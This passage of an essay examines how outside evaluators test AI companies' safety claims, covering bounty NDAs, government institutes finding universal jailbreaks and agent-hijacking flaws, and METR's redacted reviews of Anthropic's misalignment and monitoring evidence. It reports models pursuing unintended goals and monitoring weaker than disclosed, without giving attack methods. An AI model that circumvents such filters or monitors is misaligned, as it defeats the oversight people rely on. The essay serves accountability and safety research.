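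These results came from Anthropic, which set the questions and decided what counted as success. It deserves credit for reporting the second result, which made the filters look worse, though a company could keep such a result to itself. When OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5's biology safeguards, participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement that covered their findings. There are good reasons to keep a working method for extracting dangerous biological information secret, but the agreement also barred participants from saying that they had succeeded, so the public depended on OpenAI to report how its safeguards had done.

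Government institutes can privately test models for dangerous capabilities without company funding. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine commercial models under voluntary agreements. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US center had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, and users learned about them from the company afterward.

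The British institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The work took about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The difference shows that the defenses are improving but still fail, though an academic reviewer might have found nothing new in another jailbreak. University researchers could not easily have made this comparison, since they lack the institute's access and steady funding.

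An institute that relies on voluntary agreements has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, although it is hard to know whether this changes what it reports. The European Commission does not have to rely on such agreements, because the EU's AI Act gives it the power to evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them. It still needs experts, though, and its AI Office pays outside organizations for technical help.

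### METR's reviews of Anthropic

One of those organizations is METR, an American nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI systems. Most of its income comes from donations, some of them from the British institute, and a small part comes from its contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models.

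METR studies more than defenses against misuse, but its reviews cover protections such as the monitoring meant to catch a company's own model misbehaving. As with a chatbot's hidden filter, outsiders normally cannot examine this monitoring.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It argued that some evidence about its models could help criminals or competitors, so it would show this evidence to outsiders who could publish their conclusions. It requires evaluators to be independent, so they cannot own shares in the company. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that six METR employees had moved in and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. The company can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes,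 2026).

METR published one review under the older terms and an assessment under the new ones within about two weeks:

| | October 20 | November 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk from models that pursue unintended goals | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research |
| What METR saw | The internal version of one Anthropic report | A private report and extensive other unpublished data |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto the review or redact any part | To redact information that was not public |
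| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on Anthropic's internal report of August 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of a catastrophe low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, and less because of its safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

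This information is useful, and no outside researcher could have supplied it, but a break paper gives its readers much more. When Carlini broke Sabre, he published the line of code he had changed, and anybody could run it. Readers of the October review know that some examples pointed to weak monitoring, but they can't check the examples to judge whether METR read too much or too little into them.

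The new terms nominally gave METR more freedom, but its readers saw less of the evidence. METR explained in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it had redacted the evidence to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what to make of it. Other experts' opinions would have been most valuable in these cases.

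METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. The October review needed no redactions, probably because METR had seen only one report. Evaluators with deeper access will see more trade secrets, so companies will want to remove more from the evaluators' reports.

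METR does not seem to have lost its access by criticizing Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) found in a review that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. It then released an updated review alongside the original with a list of the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. In November, METR partly disagreed again in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

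These reviews come from one evaluator and one company that wanted to show it was open to criticism. Companies that expect a harsh review can choose not to invite METR, and no published review will record that decision. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it would survive losing one of them, but a smaller evaluator might not survive losing its only partner.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, argues that auditing companies' safety claims is premature because the claims are too vague to confirm or refute. Such vagueness also makes a commercial defense hard to break. Cotra thinks evaluators should investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Competing companies could then copy safety methods that work, and outside scientists, who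 gain less from fast progress, could join the debate.

Published evidence would also let people judge the evaluators. Suppose half of all safety reports have a serious flaw, a careful evaluator finds 80% of the flaws, and an overly friendly one finds 20%. Neither objects to a sound report. A report approved by the careful evaluator still has about a 17% chance of being flawed (0.1 ÷ 0.6), compared with about 44% for one approved by the friendly evaluator (0.4 ÷ 0.9). People who can't see the evidence can't tell the two approvals apart, and a company would find it easier to work with the friendly evaluator.

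Cotra admits that full openness isn't possible. When METR investigated a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it described its methods but did not release its prompts or code. Cotra still thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as the investigators could. The November assessment fell well short of that standard because the evidence METR had relied on most was missing.

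If the public can't see the evidence, a second team of evaluators could examine it instead. Two teams that studied the same material separately and reached the same conclusion would provide something like the independent re-testing that academic defenses receive. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' summary. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it was in early discussions with Hugging Face. It has not said that any of them will repeat METR's work.

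There may not be enough evaluators for that. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, so a team of six at Anthropic takes up about a quarter of them. Teams that size at all five companies it has worked with would require 30 people. Universities have many more people who know how to attack a model, but a doctoral student who spent a year on such a review might be unable to publish the evidence, and a conference would then have little to judge.
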